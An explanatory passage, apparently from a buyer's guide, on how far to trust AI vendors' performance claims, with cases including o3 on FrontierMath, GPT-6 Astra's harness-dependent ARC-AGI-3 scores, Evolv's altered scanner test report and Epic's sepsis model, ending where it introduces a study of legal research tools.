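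On the Open LLM Leaderboard, ordinary luck was a bigger problem than hidden selection. Yang and Chen examined 394 leads of one model over the model ranked just below it, and 391 lacked statistical support even before any correction for hidden tries. The median *z* was 0.17, which a model no better than its rival would match or exceed 43% of the time. Correcting for 27 hidden tries removed the support for two of the remaining three leads. The third passed one correction method but fell outside the scope of the other.

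Ranking one place higher on the leaderboard is not a good reason to pay more for a model. The leaderboard may still separate the best models from the middling ones. The audit doesn't rule this out, because neighbours in a list of 395 models are bound to be close. Two models may also differ even when one's lead over the other lacks statistical support.

### Testing a model that customers can't buy

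Testing a model with more people reduces the effect of luck on its score, but it doesn't help if the vendor enters a different model from the one it sells. In early April 2025, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick reached second place on Chatbot Arena, which confused users who preferred models ranked below it. The news report *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta* says Meta may have entered a slightly different version, "optimized for conversationality". *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Meta denied boosting its scores with an internal version, but that Yann LeCun, its former chief AI scientist, later said the company had "fudged" the results. Arena now requires a provider that releases a model early on its site to confirm in writing that it will release the same model to the public.

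In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved just over 25% of FrontierMath, a set of difficult unpublished mathematics problems on which other leading models scored below 2%. OpenAI released o3 in April 2025. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s o3* reports that Epoch AI, the research organisation that created FrontierMath, then tested the released model and got about 10%.

GizmoTechGuru's *Behind the Numbers* (2025) quotes Epoch's possible explanations. OpenAI might have used a more powerful scaffold (the software around the model), more computing power per problem, or a different selection of problems, since the benchmark had grown from 180 to 290 problems. ARC Prize, a foundation that had tested the earlier o3 on its own benchmark, added that every released version was smaller than the one it had tested. OpenAI had disclosed at the launch that the 25% came from "aggressive test-time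 compute settings".

With 180 problems in one test and 290 in the other, a 15-point difference is about four standard errors, which is too large to plausibly be luck. Outsiders can't tell how much of it came from each of the other causes, but the way a model is run can change its score a great deal. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* reports that OpenAI claimed over 32% for o3-mini with a tool for running Python code, while Epoch got 11% with its own software.

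OpenAI had also paid for the test. In *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, Epoch AI explains that OpenAI commissioned and owns the benchmark's 300 core problems. OpenAI had the solutions to all but 50, which Epoch was setting aside for independent testing. Epoch needed permission to disclose OpenAI's involvement, and received it only shortly before the o3 announcement. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known who was paying. Meyer (2025), in *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’: OpenAI’s critics seize on math benchmarking scandal*, quotes an Epoch director who apologised and said that OpenAI had agreed, but only verbally, not to train on the problems.

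None of this proves that OpenAI misused its access. A model that had memorised solutions would probably have done well in Epoch's test too, so a leak is a poor explanation for the drop to 10%. But the 25% was hard to check independently. Epoch was the natural organisation to ask, but OpenAI had hired it. Epoch could test any company's model on the problems but couldn't share them without OpenAI's written permission.

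### GPT-6 Astra and the software around a model

OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and advertised a score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar games whose rules and goals the model has to work out by playing. The benchmark's creators published their own results in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. They ran Astra with two harnesses, at six settings for how much reasoning it should do. A harness is the software, tools and instructions wrapped around a model when someone tests or uses it.

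| Reasoning effort | Score, ARC Prize's standard harness | Score, harness with OpenAI's own features | Approximate cost, standard harness | Approximate cost, OpenAI's features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
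| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |

The standard harness gives every company's model the same simple interface, and the model carries forward only the notes it saves. The other harness uses OpenAI's features to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condense long conversations. The choice of harness made far more difference than the amount of reasoning. Astra did better and cost less with OpenAI's features and no reasoning effort than with the standard harness and maximum effort.

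TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that any developer can use the features in question, so the 99.9% is a reasonable guide for customers who do. A company whose software doesn't use them should expect something closer to 62.7%, at least on tasks like these games.

Comparisons with other models are harder to defend. OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, listed Astra's 99.9% beside 7.8% for the company's previous model and 30.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. OpenAI disclosed in a footnote that Astra had used the company's own harness, but the previous model's score came from the standard one. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, which is the fair comparison and still a very large improvement. TNW admits that its launch coverage missed this. It also reports that Nvidia built a harness with which Opus 5 cleared every level, so much of Astra's apparent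 lead over Opus 5 may have come from the harness.

Several of OpenAI's figures also changed around the launch. An embargoed draft for journalists gave Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score as 98.6%, but the live post said 99.99% when Forlini checked it. This change may have an innocent explanation, because ARC Prize's results show that Astra scored 98.6% at maximum effort and 99.9% at high effort, and the post says its scores are "the maximum at any effort". Choosing the best of six effort settings added 1.3 points, while changing the harness added 37. Forlini also tracked other figures through archived copies of the post.

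| Figure in OpenAI's post | First version, 3 September | Later that day | 4 September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra's hallucination rate | 4.2% | 2% | 4.2% |
| Hallucination rate of OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.2% | 9.4% | 12.2% |
| Anthropic's Fable 5.1 on the hardest FrontierMath problems | 87.8% | 78% | 83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol on the same problems | 83% | 80.5% | 83% |

OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points, depending on the model version, the harness and the run. It said it had made fixes so that the numbers were its best estimate of the performance available to users. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at Snorkel AI, wasn't surprised, because companies are often still settling these details in the last days before a launch. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy were more suspicious. They described a practice of rerunning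 tests under different conditions to get higher scores, and noted that OpenAI's technical documentation didn't give the number of questions in its hallucination test.

The pattern looks more like haste than a plan to deceive. Some changes favoured Anthropic, whose models gained on a healthcare benchmark, and OpenAI's post later went back to 87.8% for Fable 5.1. But OpenAI's explanation is less reassuring for error rates than for high scores. A two-point variation that hardly affects a score of 98% can halve an error rate of 4.2%. Without the number of questions, readers can't tell whether 4.2% and 2% are statistically different.

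### Chosen benchmarks and leaked questions

A vendor can also run every test fairly and publish only the good results. Suppose its model and a competitor's are equally good, so each has an even chance of winning any benchmark. If the vendor runs 20 benchmarks, its model will win about ten, and a table of only those ten will show it ahead on every benchmark listed.

Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026), in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, collected the benchmarks that 11 companies highlighted in 139 model releases during 2025. Of the 231 benchmarks they found, 63.2% appeared in the announcements of a single company and 38.5% in just one release. This gives companies ample opportunity to report selectively but doesn't prove that they do, since a company may have good reasons to use a specialised or new test. OpenAI's table for Astra included some benchmarks on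 which another model scored higher. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions, Astra scored 57.2% and Fable 5.1 scored 65.0%.

Leaked questions are harder to detect, because a model may have learned from them without its developer intending it. The best check is to compare a model's scores on old questions with its scores on similar new ones. OpenAI did this for ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI was concerned that models might have seen material about the older flaws, so it built a second version from flaws of the previous three months. Astra scored 100% on the original version and 39.0% on the new one, while GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 78.5% to 5.5%.

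Leakage may not explain the whole 61-point drop, since the newer flaws could also have been harder to exploit. Even so, a buyer interested in newly discovered flaws should rely on the 39%. OpenAI deserves some credit for publishing that figure, although it gives only the 100% in the opening of its post.

Training a model on questions that merely resemble a test can also raise its score. Singh and colleagues trained models on different mixtures of data and tested them on ArenaHard, a set of 500 questions similar to those on Chatbot Arena. The model won 23.5% of its comparisons when none of its training data came from Chatbot Arena and 49.9% when 70% did, but it improved little on other tasks. Arena objected that ArenaHard uses an AI judge and isn't the live leaderboard. That is a fair limit on the result, but it doesn't explain why the model improved so little on other tasks.

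### Evidence that published scores are roughly right

These cases attracted attention because something had gone wrong, so they are weak evidence of how often published scores are misleading. Epoch AI used a less selective sample, the best model it had tested from each of eight developers. It compared each model's published score on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, with the score from its own test.

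| Model | Published score | Epoch's score | Epoch's standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7% | 84.5% | 2.2 points |
| Opus 4.1 | 74.9% | 73.2% | 3.2 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5% | 71.7% | 3.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8% | 67.0% | 2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5% | 87.0% | 2.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4% | 84.8% | 2.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1% | 70.7% | 2.7 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6% | 51.3% | 2.7 |

None of the differences was statistically significant, and Epoch concluded that developers rarely overstate their scores systematically. Even Llama 4 Maverick, the subject of the Chatbot Arena dispute, came within three points.

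The comparison can rule out large exaggeration but not small exaggeration. With standard errors of 2 to 3 points, a published score would have to be roughly 4 to 6 points too high for Epoch's test to detect the difference. On average, the published scores are 0.7 points higher than Epoch's, counting a third party's result for Mistral, which had endorsed that result but not published its own. The other seven developers' scores averaged 1.1 points higher than Epoch's, and six of the seven were higher. If scores were equally likely to be above or below Epoch's, six or more out of seven would be higher about one time in 16. This is weak evidence of slight inflation, and a buyer can usually ignore a one-point difference.

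Vendors also have little opportunity on GPQA to use the methods that produced the largest gaps. Its questions are self-contained, so a model benefits less from a harness that manages its memory or tools. Close agreement on GPQA is therefore weak evidence about tests in which a model plays games or operates software.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) looked for inflated scores across many benchmarks in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They built a statistical model that places AI models and benchmarks on one scale, so that an AI model's expected score depends on its ability and the benchmark's difficulty. They then estimated each AI model's ability twice, once from nine benchmarks that leading companies had publicly reported and once from ten that those companies had not. If companies were training for the benchmarks they advertise, the estimates from the first nine should be higher.

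The models did look slightly better, by about two or three months of normal progress. But when the researchers divided the benchmarks at random instead, they often got differences as large, with *p*-values between 0.10 and 0.37. They therefore found no statistically significant evidence that companies were optimising for benchmarks or reporting them strategically.

The study would have missed some kinds of inflation. Its authors deliberately collected fewer results from models tuned heavily for one benchmark, and some of their scores came from Epoch's tests, which would not show gains from a vendor's use of a favourable harness. Google DeepMind, whose models were in the data, funded the work and employed two of the five authors. Still, if training for advertised benchmarks had inflated scores across the industry by a year's worth of progress, the study would probably have found it.

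Most published results don't get even this much checking. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) assembled about 102,000 results for 5,816 models and found that 96.5% lacked at least one basic detail needed to repeat the test, such as the maximum length of the model's answers. For 180 combinations of model and benchmark, the paper had reports from both the developer and an outsider. The outsiders supplied 16.6% of the basic details on average, and the developers supplied none. Both of the Stanford researchers who commented on Astra are among the paper's authors.

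Of all combinations of model and benchmark, 98.2% had a score from only one party. Where several parties had reported scores, the scores differed by more than 5% in 7.2% of cases. In a narrower set of 181 groups of results from different organisations, 51.9% of the groups differed by more than 5%. These differences could go in either direction, and the 5% threshold does not account for chance. They still suggest that published scores on GPQA, which many organisations run in similar ways, are easier to trust than is typical.

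### Which scores deserve a large discount

Buyers should discount a score most heavily when it comes from a model, harness or computing budget they won't have. On the FrontierMath and ARC-AGI-3 tests, these differences accounted for gaps of 15 to 37 points, too large to treat as noise. A customer who can reproduce the vendor's set-up may need no discount. A vendor can state the model version, harness, effort setting and cost per task without revealing how the model works. If it refuses, the buyer should assume the score came from the best conditions the vendor could arrange.

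Buyers who want a model to handle new problems should give much less weight to scores on old public questions. Scores on questions written after the model's training are much better evidence. If the vendor has only scores on old questions, buyers can test the model on a few dozen of their own recent cases.

Hidden selection calls for a smaller correction. On a 400-question test, subtracting two standard errors, or about 4 points, is enough to correct for reporting the best of 27 equally good variants, and similar variants need less. This won't change a purchase if the product has 15 points to spare, but it can erase a claimed lead of 2 or 3 points over a competitor. Selective choice of benchmarks mainly weakens claims to be the best overall, without making any individual score wrong. Buyers can avoid this problem by choosing benchmarks that resemble their own work before they look at the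 vendor's results.

Buyers need to lower a score on a standard question-and-answer test only slightly if several organisations have run the test and got similar results. Based on the GPQA evidence, subtracting one to three points is usually enough.

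## Private demonstrations, confidential reports and bans on publishing tests

Outsiders can often rerun a public benchmark, but many AI products don't have one. Their vendors instead offer buyers a demonstration, or a test report that the buyer may read only under a nondisclosure agreement. How far a buyer can trust either depends mostly on how much of the test the vendor controlled.

### What a demonstration can show

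A successful demonstration proves that a system can do something at least once, which is useful to a buyer who doubted it was possible. But most buyers want to know how often the system succeeds, and they can learn little about that from one success if the vendor could try again after each failure.

Suppose a vendor films *k* attempts at a task and shows only a successful one. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − *p*)*ᵏ*.

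| How often the product works | Chance of a success to show after 1 attempt | After 5 attempts | After 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 50% | 50% | 97% | Over 99.9% |
| 20% | 20% | 67% | 99% |
| 5% | 5% | 23% | 64% |

If a vendor makes one attempt and shows it whatever happens, a success is almost five times as likely from a product that works 95% of the time as from one that works 20% of the time. If the vendor makes 20 attempts and chooses which one to show, either product will almost certainly have produced a success. The likelihood ratio is then about 1, so the audience learns almost nothing about which product it is watching.

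A vendor can't edit a live demonstration, but if it chooses the inputs, it can rehearse and may not need any retries. For example, it can show a note-taking tool on a conversation between two clear speakers in a quiet room, having checked the day before that the tool handles it well.

Google's video of its Gemini model, released on 6 December 2023, is a well-known example of an edited demonstration. In it, Gemini appeared to watch a person draw, move objects and make hand gestures, and to comment aloud almost immediately. Google disclosed in a note below the video that it had reduced the delays and shortened the answers. It later told Bloomberg that its staff had given the model typed prompts and still images from the footage.

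Google had published some of those prompts in a blog post. In the video, Gemini recognises rock, paper, scissors from a few hand movements, but in the blog post it received photographs of all three gestures together, with a hint that they belonged to a game. Oriol Vinyals, one of Gemini's leaders, said that the prompts and answers were real and that the video illustrated what developers might build. On that account, viewers could conclude that Gemini could identify the game from three photographs and a hint, but not that it could follow live video. They also could not tell how many prompts the staff had tried.

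### Evolv's paid test

Evolv Technology, a Massachusetts company, sells walk-through scanners that use sensors and AI to find weapons while visitors keep their phones and keys in their pockets. According to BBC News' *Manchester Arena's weapon scanning tech questioned*, Evolv's chief executive, Peter George, said it had signatures for "all the guns, all the bombs and all the large tactical knives".

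In October 2021 Evolv had its Express scanner tested at a football match in Columbus, Ohio, by the National Center for Spectator Sports Safety and Security (NCS4), part of the University of Southern Mississippi. In the report, which came out in March 2022, NCS4 gave the scanner an overall score of 2.84 out of 3. Evolv called the results "third party validation" and described NCS4 as "fully independent".

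IPVM, a research company that investigates security products, later obtained more than 1,000 pages of documents about the test. IPVM's *NCS4's Secretly Paid-For, Manipulated Research Results* describes a draft agreement that named Evolv as the test's sponsor, for a fixed price that two sources put at about $20,000. Evolv also sponsored at least two NCS4 luncheons, listed at $10,000 each. The published test report mentioned no financial relationship.

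Evolv helped decide what the test would measure. NCS4 sent it a template for the criteria in July 2021, and Evolv returned a first draft three weeks later and the final version the day before the test. An NCS4 director thought the list was rather short and suggested adding features that Evolv liked to show in its demonstrations. IPVM found no email in which NCS4 objected to the company's choices. Evolv disclosed part of this at the time in a press release, which said that the criteria "were developed in cooperation with the NCS4".

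Parts of the test were well designed. The three evaluators were experienced security professionals, and Evolv says it did not choose them. They watched ordinary staff screen a real crowd on a cold night, which is more demanding than a sales demonstration. They also documented serious weaknesses.

NCS4 sent Evolv a draft of its report in December 2021, and an Evolv executive replied that the results appeared "lower than expected". The report then went through at least 14 drafts. In one from January 2022, an Evolv employee used tracked changes to delete the finding that the scanner did not detect knives consistently. The final versions were a 25-page public report and a 52-page private one, which Evolv offered to share under an NDA.

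| | Public report | Private report |
|---|---|---|
| Detection of metal weapons and components | One average score, 2.7 out of 3, for eight assessments | A result for each assessment |
| Large knives | No separate result | 1.3 out of 3, with 42% missed |
| Micro-compact pistols | No separate result | 92% detected |
| Evaluators' advice on disclosure | Omitted | "Full transparency to potential customers" |

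### How the knife result disappeared

News reports disagree about how often the scanner detected large knives. BBC News reported that it missed them in 42% of 24 walkthroughs, which fits 10 misses and a 58% detection rate. NBC Chicago's *FTC finds Evolv 'made false claims,' 'misrepresented' weapons detectors' capabilities* also gives 58%, but IPVM gives 53%. IPVM's figure can't be a simple share of the same 24 walkthroughs, because 12 detections would be 50% and 13 would be 54%. IPVM may have averaged the rates for individual knives, some of which the scanner never detected, or counted a different set of trials.

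The difference matters less than the size of the test. With 10 misses in 24 independent trials, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 22% to 63%. Repeated walks with the same knife are not independent, so the real uncertainty is greater. Even a 22% miss rate would contradict a claim to detect all weapons.

The public score almost hid the knife detection result because it averaged 41 functional areas, including whether the indicator lights worked and whether a tablet displayed an icon when it lost its connection. IPVM says that knife detection counted as much as each of these. If all 41 areas had equal weight, a score of zero for knives would have lowered the overall result only from 2.84 to about 2.81. A buyer who saw 2.84 therefore could not tell that anything was wrong.

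NCS4 also did not test the scanner with large harmless objects such as laptops and umbrellas, although schools have had particular difficulty with false alarms on laptops. An early draft warned that such objects "will" cause false alerts, but an Evolv executive changed this to "may". A scanner's detection rate means little without its false-alarm rate, because increasing the sensitivity can raise both.

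NCS4 told BBC News that it had not let Evolv edit the report directly and had used tracked changes only to collect feedback. It told IPVM that it had not altered individual ratings and that the evaluators had approved any changes to their comments. Evolv's marketing chief said the company never asked for changes to scores, but IPVM's documents show that the same executive asked NCS4, the day before publication, whether it could delete a score of 2.3 for the scanner's audible alarm. NCS4 refused, but it removed another low score, saying the evaluators had not observed that feature adequately.

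NCS4 replied that its reports are "not research output or a validation of capabilities". Its programme page, *Operational Exercise*, describes the tests as a service to vendors, with criteria based on the vendors' stated capabilities. Evolv had therefore advertised a test as validation when NCS4 did not regard it as such. The test wasn't independent either, because Evolv had too much influence over its design and reporting.

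### Who saw the private report

The public learned of the knife result after IPVM requested the documents under public records law and shared them with BBC News, which published the main findings in the autumn of 2022. The university later refused a Columbus television station's request for the same report and said it had released the first copy by mistake, according to 10TV's *Investigation finds next-gen weapons detection systems used by schools, stadiums may miss*. Evolv did not dispute the report's contents. IPVM thanked the American Civil Liberties Union for defending it against legal threats over its reporting.

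In its defence, Evolv says it withheld the details only from the public. Its executives told WCNC Charlotte, a North Carolina television station, that customers could see the results if they asked. Through a form titled *NCS4 Full Report Request*, Evolv offers the report under non-disclosure to security professionals directly responsible for deploying the scanner, and it decides on each request. School board members who vote on a purchase might not qualify, and parents and reporters would not.

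Buyers' accounts of what Evolv told them differ. The school district in Charlotte, which had spent about $16.5 million, said the company had communicated all the scanner's limitations, but it couldn't say when it had learned of the NCS4 findings. In Utica, New York, where schools spent $3.7 million, the acting superintendent told Louisville Public Media (2023) that the scanner had missed a knife used in a stabbing and had twice missed a state trooper's service weapon. The Utica district said Evolv had not been forthcoming about knives.

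Columbus City Schools did not receive the NCS4 report before buying, even though the test had taken place in the same city. When 10TV asked the district's safety director about the knife results the day after broadcasting them, he said he had no major concerns and mentioned a demonstration at two of the district's schools (10TV, *Columbus City Schools to spend $3 million to install weapons detectors*). A demonstration could show him only that the scanner sometimes worked, which nobody disputed, whereas the private report contained 24 recorded trials with knives.

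A report available on request helps only buyers who know they need it. A school that read the public score had little reason to suspect a problem with knives. Evolv could have prevented the misunderstanding by sending the private results to every serious customer before the customer signed a contract.

### Would publishing the results help attackers?

Evolv argued that publication would give attackers a "blueprint" for getting past its scanners. This is a good reason to withhold some details, because a list of the knives the scanners miss, with the sensitivity settings, would help an attacker more than it would help a parent. BBC News evidently agreed, since it reported the miss rate but left out the types of knife and further details about bombs.

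The argument is weaker for the miss rate itself. If it is published, attackers learn that a knife has a fair chance of getting through, and the scanner might deter fewer of them. But schools that don't know about the weakness can't compensate for it by continuing to search bags. Evolv could also have kept its weak points secret without publicly claiming to have none, for instance by advertising only the detection of guns. Attackers gain nothing from learning who paid for a test, wrote the criteria or edited the report.

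Totals from other trials have been released without revealing how to evade the scanner. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, reports that a 2024 trial in the New York subway produced 118 false alarms in 2,749 scans and found 12 knives and no guns. Those figures don't include a miss rate, because nobody knows how many weapons went through undetected. Evolv said its scanners found 170,000 guns and knives in 2022, but when 10TV asked co-founder Anil Chitkara how many they might have missed, he answered "I don't know". Only a test in which someone deliberately carries weapons through can measure misses, which is why the private report was valuable.

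Evolv has since become clearer about its tests. Its current list separates a test it commissioned in 2024 from tests by other organisations, including a government laboratory. Evolv shares the commissioned report under an NDA, but authorised bodies can request some of the others directly from the testers. Buyers who can do this should, because the vendor then cannot choose which version they read.

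### The Federal Trade Commission's case

On 26 November 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, announced a complaint against Evolv and a settlement. The FTC alleged that the company had falsely claimed its scanner detected all weapons and had exaggerated the scanner's advantages over metal detectors. According to the complaint, school officials raised the scanner's sensitivity after the Utica stabbing and got a false-alarm rate of 50%.

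In *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, Ferguson (2024) summarises a separate charge that Evolv advertised "fully independent" testing by NCS4 without disclosing that it had helped to design the test, worked with NCS4 to remove negative findings and sponsored luncheons at NCS4 conferences. This charge matters for other vendors too, because it treats misleading buyers about who controlled a test as deceptive, whether or not the vendor also makes false claims about the product.

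Evolv may still make claims about its scanners' detection, false alarms and test results under the court order attached to the FTC's *Motion to Approve Proposed Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024), if the claims are not misleading and the company already holds reliable evidence for them. The law requires much the same of advertisers generally. Some reports wrongly gave the impression that the settlement forbids Evolv to discuss its scanners' accuracy at all, and EFF asked what the company would have left to sell.

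Evolv also had to let some schools cancel contracts signed between April 2022 and June 2023, without a refund of what they had already paid. Holyoak (2024), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, supported the complaint but not this remedy, and Ferguson thought it was at the very edge of the agency's powers. The right to cancel excludes schools that bought 15 or more scanners, or that first ran a pilot of at least 30 days, presumably because schools that ran a pilot could judge the scanners for themselves. That reasoning is fair for false alarms, which staff see every day, but a school learns very little about missed knives from a month of ordinary use.

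Evolv neither admitted nor denied the allegations. It said the FTC had challenged only how its past marketing had described its products, not their core efficacy. The settlement harmed Evolv less than a finding against the product might have. Law360's *In re Evolv Technologies Holdings Inc. Securities Litigation* reports that the company agreed in principle in August 2025 to pay investors $15 million over related claims. SecurityInfoWatch's *Evolv Expands Weapons Detection Footprint as Customers Embrace Broader Security Platform* (2026) says Evolv gained 70 customers in the second quarter of 2026.

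### Contracts that forbid customers to publish tests

An NDA usually covers what the vendor shows the buyer. Some software licences also forbid customers to publish the results of their own tests. Such a term is often called a DeWitt clause, after David DeWitt, a University of Wisconsin computer scientist. In 1983 he and two colleagues published a benchmark comparing database systems, on which Oracle's product did badly. Oracle then barred customers from publishing benchmark results without its permission, and other database companies adopted similar terms.

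Vendors have a reasonable argument for these clauses, since database speed depends heavily on configuration and a rival can easily make a product look slow by setting it up badly. But a ban also suppresses careful tests. If the vendor can grant permission after seeing the results, it will tend to approve the flattering ones, and readers will see a biased selection even if every published figure is correct.

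American law limits such bans but does not prohibit them entirely. In 2003 a New York court ruled against Network Associates, which made McAfee antivirus software and had told customers not to publish reviews or benchmark results without its consent. The court objected to the wording because it could mislead customers into thinking that a law, not just the contract, prohibited publication. It did not hold that every ban on publishing benchmarks is invalid.

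The FTC has also acted against sellers of weight-loss supplements who allegedly used "gag clauses" to threaten customers over negative reviews. The Consumer Review Fairness Act of 2016 voids many such clauses in standard contracts that individuals cannot negotiate. A hospital or school district that negotiates its own contract shouldn't count on that protection.

As a compromise, Amazon's and Google's cloud services have allowed customers to publish benchmarks if they include enough information for others to repeat the tests. This requirement deals with unfair tests much better than a ban does. In 2021 Databricks, which sells data-analysis software, dropped its own ban and publicly urged competitors to do the same.

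Bans have not stopped people from publishing tests of general-purpose AI models. Epoch AI, Arena and many others publish scores for the leading companies' models, and the companies publish scores for one another's. Developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic have restricted the use of their services to build competing models, but this is different from restricting the publication of test results. Sellers of specialised products often negotiate contracts in private, so it is hard to know how many of those contracts ban publishing tests.

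Buyers should check the contract on the day they sign it, including any policies it incorporates, for restrictions on publishing test results. A confidentiality clause that covers "performance information" can also restrict publication, so searching for "benchmark" is not enough. If a buyer wants to share results with other hospitals or schools, it should ask for permission before signing, while the vendor could still lose the sale.

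### How to run a useful closed demonstration

A closed demonstration can provide good evidence if the buyer controls the parts the vendor would otherwise choose. The buyer should select inputs from its own work, with difficult and ordinary cases in realistic proportions. For a detector, the inputs should include plenty of cases that should not trigger an alert. A school testing a weapons scanner would run students' laptops and water bottles through it, as well as weapons carried by police officers, all at the sensitivity the school intends to use.

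The vendor may need to know in advance what kind of input to expect, but not the inputs themselves. The buyer can give a sealed copy of the inputs, with the correct answers and the scoring rule, to someone both sides trust. Keeping it sealed until the session starts prevents the vendor from rehearsing and the buyer from swapping in harder cases. The vendor should record the product's version and settings beforehand and keep them unchanged until the last trial is over.

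Both sides then need to agree beforehand on how many trials to run and how many failures to tolerate if the vendor claims a success rate of, say, 95%.

| Agreed test | Chance of passing if the true rate is 95% | If it is 80% | If it is 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 trials, at most 2 failures | 92% | 21% | 4% |
| 60 trials, at most 6 failures | 97% | 3% | Under 0.1% |

Twenty trials fit into an afternoon and are enough to expose a product that works only 70% of the time. They are less good at exposing one that works 80% of the time, because the better product is only about 4.5 times as likely to pass. With 60 trials, it is about 31 times as likely to pass. Both tests need a different input for each trial, and neither could support a claim of one error in 100,000.

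During a private demonstration, someone who doesn't work for the vendor should record every result, including crashes, timeouts and any help from the vendor's staff. A retry counts as a success only if customers would retry in the same way, and the record should still show the first failure. If the vendor stops early, the record should list the remaining trials as not completed and keep them in the total.

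Finally, the vendor should give written permission to report the totals before anyone knows what they are. It should cover the number of trials, the number of failures of each broad type, the product's version and settings, and who chose the inputs and paid for the session. A scanner company, for example, could reasonably keep secret which knife models it tested if the buyer may publish how many knives went through and how many the scanner missed. A reporter who can't get these terms can still attend, but should tell readers that the vendor controlled what was shown.

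## What independent measurement found after products were bought

Many buyers sign without testing the product themselves. They often learn about its reliability later, from academics, auditors or journalists who measure it in use. Some of these outside testers have confirmed the vendor's figure, while others have found errors that the vendor's advertising had seemed to rule out, usually because they and the vendor were counting different things.

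### Epic's sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and patients do better if doctors treat it early. In 2018 Epic Systems, which makes patient-record software, released a model that scores each hospital patient's risk of developing sepsis. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted the model, whose workings Epic kept proprietary. Epic's fact sheet gave an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, according to *Epic’s widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds* in Becker's Hospital Review. The AUC, or area under the curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who doesn't. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model would score 1.

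Researchers at the University of Michigan's hospitals, which used Epic's sepsis prediction model, checked its scores against the records of 27,697 patients over 38,455 stays. They did not count alerts that came after a clinician had acted. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) reported an AUC of 0.63. The model missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis and raised many false alerts, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* (2021).

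Epic blamed poor calibration, which could explain why the model missed so many patients at a particular alert setting but does little to explain the AUC, which depends only on how the model ranks patients. One of the researchers gave a better explanation in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, saying that Epic "isn't wrong" in its analysis but had defined sepsis by billing codes, which he considered imprecise and not clinically meaningful. The model also used antibiotic orders as an input. Doctors who order antibiotics usually suspect an infection already, so the model could score well by flagging patients whom doctors had noticed first.

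Later studies found that the model's performance depended heavily on the hospital. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that outside researchers had measured AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83. Epic's figure could therefore have been accurate at one hospital while the model did no better than guessing at another. Malcom, in *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, describes a follow-up study of more than 800,000 patient encounters, in which the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses.

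Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which hospitals could tune to their own patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems. Epic had measured an AUC of 0.83 to 0.86 at three sites; the researchers' cited source for this figure is a Microsoft Teams meeting with two people from the company. For the comparison, the researchers set the alert threshold at each site so that the model caught 60% of the sepsis cases it could score.

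| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Share of flagged patients who developed sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases excluded for lack of an early blood count | 30.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 20.0% |
| Share of all sepsis cases caught, counting those exclusions as missed | 42% | 51% | 54% | 48% |

This time the results supported Epic's figure, and two of the four sites exceeded it. On the same patients, the original model's AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. But a hospital that looked only at the AUC would still be surprised by how many alarms were false. Between 74% and 87% of flagged patients did not develop sepsis, mainly because few patients do. The exclusions follow Epic's own advice, since the model is unreliable in the first hour without a blood count, but hospitals have to treat the excluded patients too.

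The study may slightly overstate the new model's performance. Doctors saw its alerts, which could have prompted some of the tests and antibiotics that the researchers used to define sepsis. All four sites had also tuned the model, so a hospital that skips this step can't rely on the results. Epic reported that 95 organisations were using the second version in August 2025 and more than 100 were still using the original.

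### Legal research tools sold as free of hallucinations

LexisNexis, one of the two companies that dominate American legal research, advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations" for its Lexis+ AI tool. An executive at its rival Thomson Reuters said its Westlaw tool cut hallucinations "to nearly zero". Both tools look up legal documents and pass them to a language model, which writes an answer from them. Neither company had published evidence for its claim when Magesh, Surani and colleagues tested the products for *Hallucination-Free?* (2024).

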